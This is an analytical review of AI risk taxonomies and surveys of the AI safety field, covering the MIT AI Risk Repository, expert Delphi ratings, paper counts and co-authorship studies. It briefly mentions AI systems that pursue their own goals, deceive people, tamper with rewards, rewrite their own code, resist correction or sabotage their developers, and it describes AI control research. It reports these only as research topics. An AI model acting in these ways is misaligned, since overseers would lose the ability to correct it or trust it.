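To sort the 1,725 risks, Slattery and colleagues used a method from health research called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Try to put each risk into one of its categories, using its own definitions.
3. Set aside the risks that do not fit and look for themes among them.
4. Reword, add or rearrange categories to make room for those themes.
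5. Repeat with the revised version until every relevant risk has a place.

Starting from an existing taxonomy is quicker than inventing categories from nothing and usually gives a more coherent result, but that taxonomy shapes how the team sees everything afterwards. Slattery and colleagues tried to limit this effect by coding each risk according to its author's exact words.

The AI Risk Repository went through the process twice because some of its sources classified risks by how they come about and others by what they do to people. The risks from one kind of source did not fit the categories from the other.

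The causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository started from Yampolskiy's pathways and went through three revisions. Yampolskiy had a single list of causes, in which "on purpose" and "by mistake" described people and "independently" described the AI system. The new version classifies risks separately by who or what caused them and by whether the outcome was expected. A coder can therefore distinguish an AI system that deceives people in pursuit of a goal from one that misinforms them by accident.

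For effects they started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It was among the most cited documents in the collection and had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories. Weidinger and colleagues had sorted the risks of language models into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
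- misinformation;
- malicious uses;
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as misplaced trust in a chatbot;
- environmental and socioeconomic harms.

Three kinds of risk most often did not fit the six existing domains. Failures of AI systems themselves, including the pursuit of unintended goals, became a seventh domain. Attacks on AI systems were combined with privacy in a broader domain of privacy and security. Competition between developers and the failure of governments to keep up were added to the socioeconomic domain.

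Six of the seven domains come from a paper about language models, and the taxonomy still reflects that origin. It has no separate category for machines that move, so a fatal crash by a self-driving car would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", along with a chatbot's arithmetic errors.

### The two taxonomies

The causal taxonomy has three questions, each with three possible answers. The shares below are based on the 1,480 risks that the team could code this way.

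| Question | Answers and shares |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: was the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers both risks that are described unclearly and risks with mixed causes, such as one that arises from how people and an AI system interact. Read literally, "Intentional" would include even pollution that a company expects from its data centres but does not want.

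The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages give the share of documents that mention each one.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
| Privacy and security (67%) | Compromise of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
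| Misinformation (47%) | False or misleading information (37%); pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
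| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and worse employment (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks (7%) |

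Suppose a document warns that people will use language models to write fake news for political gain. Under the causal taxonomy, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is after deployment. The risk's domain is "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale", not "false or misleading information", which is for falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. The domains can overlap, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant one.

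Another document might describe the same danger as "chatbots spreading false political claims". The coders do not guess at intentions that an author leaves out, so they would code the entity as AI and the intent as "other", and would probably place the risk in the misinformation domain. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore count toward different categories.

The domain taxonomy is supposed to sort risks by their effects, but several subdomains are causes. Competition between developers, for example, harms people indirectly, such as through a badly tested product, and such products have their own subdomain. The line between "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" is particularly hard to draw. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain the distinction in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later study led by members of the same team.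 A risk belongs with weapons if a person has to wield the AI, and with capabilities if the harm could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits both.

### What the counts measure

The database's 1,725 entries are categories and subcategories as the original authors wrote them, though Slattery and colleagues sometimes call them "distinct risks". If 40 documents each have a heading for privacy, the database has at least 40 entries for privacy. The team also found that 87 entries, including one that read only "Governance - Regulation", did not meet its definition of a risk.

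A document that divides its subject finely contributes more entries, so it has more weight in a count of risks. Multi-agent risks make up 3 per cent of all risks and appear in 7 per cent of the documents, or about five of them. Competitive dynamics makes up only 1 per cent of risks but appears in 21 per cent of the documents. Counting documents seems fairer, although it counts successive works by one team separately. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, account for three of the 74 documents.

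The totals also change with the choice of documents. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported on the first version, which attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans. After 31 more documents were added, the figures were 42 and 38 per cent. This is most likely because the new documents described risks differently, not because AI systems had become less responsible for them.

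Coding errors could also affect these results. One person coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team, and Slattery and colleagues list the lack of duplicate extraction and coding as a limitation. The gap between risks attributed to AI (42 per cent) and to humans (38 per cent) is about 60 risks, so a second coder could close it by moving 30 risks, or one in 50, from "AI" to "human". Experts disagree more often than that on most classification tasks. The gap between risks after deployment (62 per cent) and before it (13 per cent) is far too large for such disagreements to close. But nobody outside the team has shown that the categories give consistent results, and the timing question fits modern AI poorly because developers keep retraining models after release.

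None of these figures measures how likely or serious a risk is. Authors may write mostly about harm after deployment because most harm happens then, or because it is easier to see. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance depends on evidence they did not review. They are less careful when they suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the share of risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for the share attributed to AI. This assumes that the shares reflect actual risks, and even a human-caused risk, such as the theft of a model, may need a technical standard.

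The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the range is from one to 20. When the repository launched in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough classification overlooked about 30 per cent of the risks. The broadest document in the 2026 version still omits four subdomains, or 17 per cent.

| Work | Subdomains covered | Domains covered |
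|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 3 | AI system safety |
| Yampolskiy | 4 | AI system safety; malicious actors; privacy and security |
| Critch and Russell | 4 | AI system safety; malicious actors; socioeconomic harm |
| Everitt and colleagues | 5 | AI system safety; privacy and security |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on catastrophic risks | 6 | AI system safety; malicious actors; socioeconomic harm |
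| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | 13 | All except AI system safety |

According to this coding, the five works on AI safety and catastrophe do not cover discrimination, misinformation or human-computer interaction, while Weidinger and colleagues cover everything except the safety of AI systems themselves. This shows a clear division between AI ethics and AI safety. Low coverage is not a fault in a survey of alignment, which is not meant to cover hate speech, but it becomes a problem when a company uses one such list as its only checklist.

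Some of the blanks are debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people handing decisions to AI systems and losing the skills to take them back, which sounds very much like "loss of human agency and autonomy". The coders did not mark them as covering that subdomain, perhaps because the passage falls under a heading about competition and each entry could go in only one subdomain.

AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer or deserve rights, appears in only two documents. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. They also expect multi-agent risks to matter more as AI systems interact more. Both views are reasonable, but they rest on arguments about the technology rather than on the low counts, which show only that few authors have included these subjects in general lists of risks.

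### Expert ratings of the same risks

Slattery and colleagues wrote that the field needed estimates of likelihood and severity, and Saeri and colleagues set out to supply them. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

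The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts first assumed "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks before late 2030. Here are the five risks they rated most severe, with the share of the Repository's documents that mention each one.

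| Risk | Documents that mention it | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Using the Repository's counts to set priorities would produce a very different ranking from these experts'. Unfair discrimination is the subdomain that the most documents mention, but it is not in the experts' top five. Two of the three risks tied for first place appear in about a quarter of the documents or fewer.

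The order within the top five means little, since the severity scores differ by 0.05 at most. The probabilities are also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent, and it reflects only variation among the experts, not the chance that they are all wrong in the same direction.

Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. These numbers are high, but the threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. A loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths, and the Flash Crash of 2010 temporarily wiped out about ten times as much in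 share value. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad, and that experts may have had different ones in mind. They also described the "pragmatic" measures only briefly, so each expert had to imagine a policy.

The 18 probabilities do not together imply a near-certainty of disaster, because the same event could count under several headings. A cyberattack, for example, might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

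The choice of panel may have raised the estimates. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists specialists in AI risk at large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and university researchers. People who work on a danger probably take it more seriously than others do, though they also know more about it.

The ratings for AI welfare are the least reliable. The scale covered harms such as human deaths and financial losses but had no entry for harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt its entry for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the team left the results out of its main charts.

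The experts also thought that users and the general public were most exposed to the risks, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for reducing them. The causal taxonomy lacks this detail, since "human" there can mean a criminal, a careless user or a chief executive.

### Versions and tools

The Repository has had four versions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives their approximate sizes.

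| Version | Classifications added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The nine classifications added in April 2025 had about 67 categories each, compared with about 23 each for those added the previous December. The growth of the database is therefore a poor measure of how many new dangers people have thought of.

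The December 2025 additions include two taxonomies based on past incidents, one on 499 reported incidents with generative AI and the other on 135 incidents with chatbots. Up to March 2025 the team accepted 22 of the 44 documents that people recommended, but from then until December it accepted only nine of 78. This may be because few broad classifications remain to be found, or because people have started to recommend narrower ones.

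Updates have been less frequent than planned. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to publish one every quarter in 2025, but it published two. In August 2026 it still listed the December 2025 version as the latest, and in November 2026 its *About Us* page still gave the totals from the third version. The Initiative's main page for the Repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, whereas the journal article has them the other way round, so it is clearer to cite subdomains by name.

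The group also uses the domain taxonomy to organize other data. Its incident tracker uses a language model to sort reports of real events by domain and rate the harm those events caused. The ratings cover 13 kinds of harm, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the reports are voluntary and that the tracker cannot capture harms spread over many events, such as job losses. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a database of more than 2,200 measures for reducing risks.

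*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that brings these collections together. A user who selects "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" can see predictions from the literature, reported incidents, and the laws and policies that apply. The site shows the data side by side, but users have to work out the connections themselves.

The comparison could correct one of the Repository's main weaknesses, its dependence on what authors choose to write about. But Michaels and colleagues point out that each incident is assigned only one domain even when it belongs in several, and that the collection of laws and policies leans towards the United States. A subdomain with many predicted risks and few incidents is also hard to interpret. The danger may be exaggerated, still be in the future, or be a harm that nobody would report as an incident, such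 as the slow concentration of power.

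## AI Safety for Everyone and the counting of peer-reviewed papers

The AI Risk Repository counts the risks that appear in general taxonomies. Other researchers have counted papers to find out what people in AI safety work on. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt in *AI safety*. For each of about a dozen topics, they wrote a search query, adjusted it until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant, and ran it on three academic databases for the years 1985 to 2019. They found strong growth since 2015, most of it in work on making AI decisions understandable to people.

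Such a count depends heavily on choices researchers make beforehand. In the queries Juric and colleagues used, papers that mention "existential risk" and AI count towards AI ethics, while fairness is a branch of technical safety. Most later writers would put existential risk under technical safety and fairness under ethics. Juric and colleagues also warned that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments.

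In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) write that public discussion increasingly treats AI safety as the project of preventing existential risk. They counted papers to test whether the research matches this description. They think the description excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures. A count of papers can't test the last claim, because it is about how readers react.

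### From 2,783 papers to 383

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain all of the following:

- a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence", "AGI", "machine learning" or "reinforcement learning";
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which the query writes as safe\*, robust\* and align\*;
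- a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or decommissioning a system.

The last condition excludes very few papers, because the permitted words include "model", "system" and "data", and almost any abstract about machine learning would contain at least one of them.

The search found 2,666 papers, excluding duplicates. That is surprisingly few, since words this common almost certainly occur together in many more indexed papers, so the printed query may leave out a restriction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also started from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and followed citations to find 117 more. This citation search added some well-known preprints.

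They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe algorithms, and papers that applied only to one narrow domain.

The rule about motivation is the main criterion separating safety research from ordinary machine learning. If two teams published the same method for ignoring faulty sensor readings, and only one mentioned safety in its introduction, only that team's paper would count as safety research.

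### Eight types of risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added their own keywords to each paper and grouped the results into eight types of risk, building on a classification from DeepMind.

| Type of risk | What it covers | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors caused by mislabelled data, unusual examples or corrupted inputs | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings people cannot see or check, including breaches of privacy | 72 | 15.2% |
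| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or design choices, and failure to adapt when requirements change | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want, and neglect of the wider setting | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration | Dangerous actions by agents that learn by trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Deliberately misleading inputs, poisoned training data and backdoors | 49 | 10.3% |
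| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time or differ from those in training | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite their own code, tamper with their rewards or resist correction; existential risk | 20 | 4.2% |

The review presents these as percentages of papers, but there are 475 labels for 383 papers, so some papers must have more than one. The noise and outliers label applies to 29 per cent of the papers, and undesirable behaviour to 5 per cent.

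The smallest type of paper includes direct discussions of existential risk and mathematical proofs about ideal rational agents. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an article for policymakers, calls the share of papers that deal explicitly with extinction "very small". About two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete technique for reducing some risk.

### AI safety as safety engineering

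Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from this evidence that AI safety extends the safety work that accompanied earlier technologies. They mapped which terms occur together in the papers' abstracts, found four clusters, and matched each to an older field. Work on trust, accountability and human welfare has the same purpose as safety work in aviation and medicine. Research on agents that must obey constraints in uncertain environments resembles control theory. Making classifiers accurate on messy data resembles reliability engineering, and defending them against attack resembles cybersecurity.

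"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that researchers should keep studying existential risk, but as one concern among many, and that it should not define the field. Kasirzadeh's article applies this conclusion to policy. It proposes mandatory robustness tests for systems in critical settings, a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, expert bodies that audit models, and public money for open-source tools to oversee them.

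The resemblance is real but too weak to support the argument. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines likelihood with severity, and harm means harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. A classifier that handles mislabelled photographs badly is unreliable, but whether it is unsafe depends on how it is used, and a paper that only reports better accuracy does not address that. By this standard, some of the papers in the largest category may not be safety research.

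One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that today's strict rules for aircraft came from decades of learning from failures. People who worry about extinction are likely to disagree, because the aircraft industry survives a crash and can study the wreckage, while they fear that the first serious AI failure would leave no one to learn from it. Her reply works for every risk that people can survive and learn from, which includes most of those in the table above. For extinction, it assumes that people would survive the early failures, which is the point in dispute.

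The other objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money that safety needs. Kasirzadeh grants that focusing on extinction has some value but thinks it backfires when it crowds out other research or damages public trust. That may be right, but the review has no data on funding or trust, so it does not show whether either has happened.

### What the search could find

In machine learning, "robust" usually describes a method that copes with noise or outliers, so a search for the word will find many papers on those topics, and they form the largest category. The rule about motivation removes only some of this circularity, because almost any paper can include a sentence like "we need reliable systems".

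If we exclude the largest type, which the search word inflated, undesirable behaviour rises from 4.2 to 5.5 per cent of the remaining labels (20 of 365). Papers openly about existential risk are a small minority of this literature either way, so the inflation does not explain the main result.

The boundary between "lack of control enforcement" and undesirable behaviour matters more. Lack of control enforcement includes agents whose goals diverge from human preferences. It also includes mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that does its own optimising, perhaps for a different goal. Juric and colleagues considered mesa-optimisation important mainly for long-term research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the same paper on reward tampering under both types. Together the two types make up 16 per cent of the labels, or 21 per cent without noise and outliers.

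Classifying papers by technical fault also doesn't show why people did the research. The 2021 list of unsolved problems gave little prominence to existential risk, so a reviewer who went by its text would record robustness and monitoring and miss that this risk was at least one author's reason for writing it.

The largest gap is in what the databases do not hold. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are frank about this and list four limits:

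- The review is a snapshot from November 2023.
- The focus on peer-reviewed work "inherently excludes a significant portion" of the field, and following citations to influential preprints only partly makes up for it.
- The extra keywords bring in the annotators' own bias.
- The review leaves out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central to some communities.

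"AI Safety for Everyone" argues that its annotators' bias had little effect because the review covered 383 papers. A large sample evens out random errors, but it would not correct a consistent lean towards one reading. The review could also include relatively little research on chatbots, because ChatGPT had been public for only eleven months at the time and peer review is slow.

Counting only peer-reviewed papers leaves out more work on existential risk than on noisy data, because researchers who worry about superintelligence have long published on forums and on their own organisations' websites. Arb Research's yearly catalogue covers those places for this reason.

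"AI Safety for Everyone" shows that hundreds of peer-reviewed papers try to make AI safer without relying on any view about extinction, so nobody has to hold such a view to work on AI safety. The review cannot establish what share of the whole field these papers represent.

### Does existential risk define the field?

Counting papers cannot settle the definition of AI safety, because someone must first decide which papers to count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They answer that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but work with a narrower one in practice and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

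They agree with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh that catastrophe should not define AI safety. But they reject the idea that it is a branch of safety engineering, because they think both framings draw arbitrary lines between efforts to prevent harm. These distinctions affect whom governments consult as experts, what researchers read, and which projects funders take seriously.

Defining the field by its aim avoids the problem with search words but keeps the problem with motives, since whether an algorithm counts as safety research depends on why someone built it. The definition also leaves open how to divide funding, because a person who thinks extinction is likely could accept it and still want to spend the entire budget on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini sensibly say that people should judge each effort on its merits, but the two sides disagree about those merits.

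Fearnley and Habli cite the review as one of several attempts to defend a definition, and decline to add another. They say that "safety" in AI first covered harm to health, property and the environment, then expanded to other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. On this account, the concerns of both sides of the dispute are later additions. However, they start from safety science partly because other writers, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, trace AI safety back to it, so their account isn't independent support for that history.

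Roytburg and Miller (2025) give a different history in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, and treat *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the paper that turned those worries into technical work. Their search terms follow from this history and include "power-seeking", "shutdown problem" and "existential risk".

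### Measuring the divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller investigated how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They describe two complaints that keep the groups apart. Critics of safety research say it diverts talent, money and attention to unlikely disasters and away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Critics of ethics research say that a call for "justice" gives engineers nothing definite to build.

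They collected 102,329 papers, which were all those published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, except two 2025 proceedings that were not yet available. They then wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.

When Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41 per cent for the safety list and 56 per cent for the ethics list. So they had a language model read each title and abstract, which cut the total to 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of these decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw agreement rate (111/120), so the real kappa must be lower.

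The keywords also determined each paper's camp. A paper that matched only safety words was "pure safety" (2,874 papers), one that matched only ethics words was "pure ethics" (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. The safety list oddly includes "interpretability", "testing" and "validation", which ethics researchers also use. Authors were labeled by pooling the matches across their papers, and the analysis of authors covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

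The main result is about homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. If 600 safety researchers and 400 ethics researchers chose co-authors at random, both ends of a link would be in safety 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time and both in ethics 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. Homophily would then be 52 per cent even though nobody preferred their own camp. With 900 and 100 researchers, it would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 per cent. We therefore can't interpret a high figure without knowing the sizes of the groups.

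Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent, meaning that this share of links joined two authors from the same camp. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent were to another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 per cent were to another ethics author. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 crossing between the camps. Safety authors would then hold about 55 per cent of the link ends and ethics authors about 45 per cent. With those shares, random mixing would put about 51 per cent of links within a camp (0.55² + 0.45²), far below the 83 per cent observed.

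Part of the gap comes from the method, though, because an author's label depends on the same papers that create the links. Two people who write their only two papers together will always get the same label, whatever they think about AI. Someone labelled pure safety can't have written with someone labelled pure ethics, because their joint paper would have to match a keyword from one list, and the other person would then no longer count as pure. All 17 crossing links must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which removes this dependence and makes the chance level look lower than it should.

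Just over half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) also have mixed records, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities. The study does not include a comparison with other specialisms. Researchers mostly write with people who work on the same topic, so the figure for speech recognition and robotics may be just as high.

### Who connects the two camps

According to the abstract of "Mind the Gap!", 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of these chains.

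When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the same measure came to 86.4 per cent, under two points from the figure with the real labels. The difference is statistically significant but too small to give much support to the idea that a few go-betweens hold the field together. Nearly all of the concentration would be there without the camps, because in any network of co-authors a few prolific people with many collaborators lie on most of the short routes.

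They also report that the top 1 per cent of authors carry none of the chains once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, and call this fragility. One per cent of 4,564 is about 46 people, so all of them have already been removed by then, and the share is also zero in the shuffled networks.

The divide looks milder when measured by the distance between researchers. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Pairs of ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected within five steps, at 15.0 per cent.

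The homophily result is the most useful one because it suggests that the two groups usually write separately. It is weaker evidence of whether they read each other because, as Roytburg and Miller note, co-authorship does not measure influence.

### Shared ground

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which first appeared in March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. Their ethics collection has 1,775 papers, the complete output of two conferences since 2018. For safety, they extended the collection from their earlier review with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and a later revision includes preprints. This increased the safety collection from 383 papers to 1,780, which partly fixes the earlier review's main weakness.

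In this larger collection, words for catastrophic risk, backdoors and technical bugs distinguish the titles and abstracts of safety papers from those of ethics papers. The distinctive subjects of the ethics papers include racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. Existential risk may therefore be a fair clue to which community a paper comes from, even if it is a poor description of what most safety researchers do.

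The overlap is considerable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe seven risks that both groups study:

- systems that people cannot interpret or explain;
- badly specified requirements;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce;
- weak governance;
- lack of openness about data;
- conditions that differ from those in training;
- malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often study the same subject with different aims. In work on explanations, an ethics researcher may ask whether someone rejected by an algorithm learns anything they can act on, while a safety researcher studies the network's internals to predict and control it. When conditions change after training, safety researchers measure how much performance drops, and ethics researchers ask whether the system has become unfair.

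Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each AI safety and AI ethics paper on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. The most common result, which they call "disengagement", accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers with available text. Of the other 163 papers, 72 discuss both fields' concerns without connecting them much, 59 combine the two, and 32 attack the other field. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32.

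The 95.4 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, which the scoring cannot detect. A paper on training a robot arm gets the same low score as one whose author is avoiding an argument, and most papers in any field have no reason to discuss neighbouring fields. The scores are also not very reliable. When the researchers first rated 272 papers themselves, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement.

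Among the rare papers that engage with both fields, methods for teaching systems what people want appear in 25 per cent of the joint papers and 38 per cent of those attacking the other field, but only 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. The two fields come together, and also disagree, over whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 joint papers works on robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20 per cent of the disengaged papers.

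*AI Safety for Everyone* expects that treating AI safety as engineering will bring more people into a common discussion, but ethics and safety researchers have so far engaged with each other least in the most engineering-like research. An engineering framing might still attract software testers and aviation experts, whose work neither collection samples.

Of the joint projects Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, the most concrete concerns safeguards that interfere with one another. Researchers have found that some methods for making language models less toxic also bias them against marginalised groups. Others have proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing only one of the two. A safety team that measures toxicity and an ethics team that measures bias could each report success on its own test while making the other's problem worse.

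## The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is the third edition of Arb Research's yearly catalogue. It covers the forums and company websites that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out of their count of peer-reviewed papers.

The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. Its compilers complained that most maps of the field were out of date, and that nobody had an overview of what everyone was doing or which ideas people had dropped or renamed. They argued that the field could not use its resources better without knowing where they were going.

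The compilers call the review "shallow" partly because they specialize in almost none of its subjects. They spent about two hours on each of the 74 entries on research agendas, or roughly 150 hours in total, not counting the search for sources.

### What counts as an agenda

An agenda in the Shallow Review usually covers several papers and often several organisations. The review groups work by similar methods and aims, but also by shared leaders or collaborators, and it acknowledges that some of the resulting groups are much more coherent than others. Anthropic's work on circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations, is a coordinated programme. "Iterative alignment", which repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its outputs, has no leader, and many of the people who do it would not consider themselves part of a group. The review estimates that iterative alignment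 has more than 500 full-time workers, compared with three for the "learning-theoretic agenda", which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems.

A typical entry has a short description and a "theory of change", which explains how the work would make AI safer if it went well. It then lists some of the researchers, funders, published criticisms and outputs of the year. For example, the entry on AI control covers work on getting useful work out of AI systems while assuming that they are trying to sabotage their developers. It lists 22 outputs and an estimated staff of 5 to 50, a range too wide to do much more than distinguish a large agenda from a tiny one.

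The compilers arranged the agendas as a tree, from broad to narrow, but let a paper appear in several places. The 2023 edition had put each piece of work in only one cluster. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears in four places: the entries on emergent misalignment, on shaping a model's character, and on comparing a model before and after further training, and the list of OpenAI's work. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Readers can find the paper by any of these four routes, but nobody can work out the size of the field by adding up the entries.

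### From thousands of links to about 700

The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The compilers collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and every post about AI on its sister site LessWrong. They also used conference pages, other people's reading lists and a less systematic search of a year of Twitter posts.

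The compilers' figures for how many links they collected and kept don't quite agree. In one passage, they write that the review includes about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Elsewhere they write that they scraped more than 3,000 links, or 3,300, and kept about 800. Some of the difference may come from counting at different stages, or from counting a paper once for each place it appears. The review lacks the flow diagram that a systematic review would use to show these counts, but readers can check its published data and code, which is more than most narrative reviews offer.

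The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition about 300. The compilers say the count rose to 800 because they searched more thoroughly and the field had grown. They estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase probably comes from the more thorough search.

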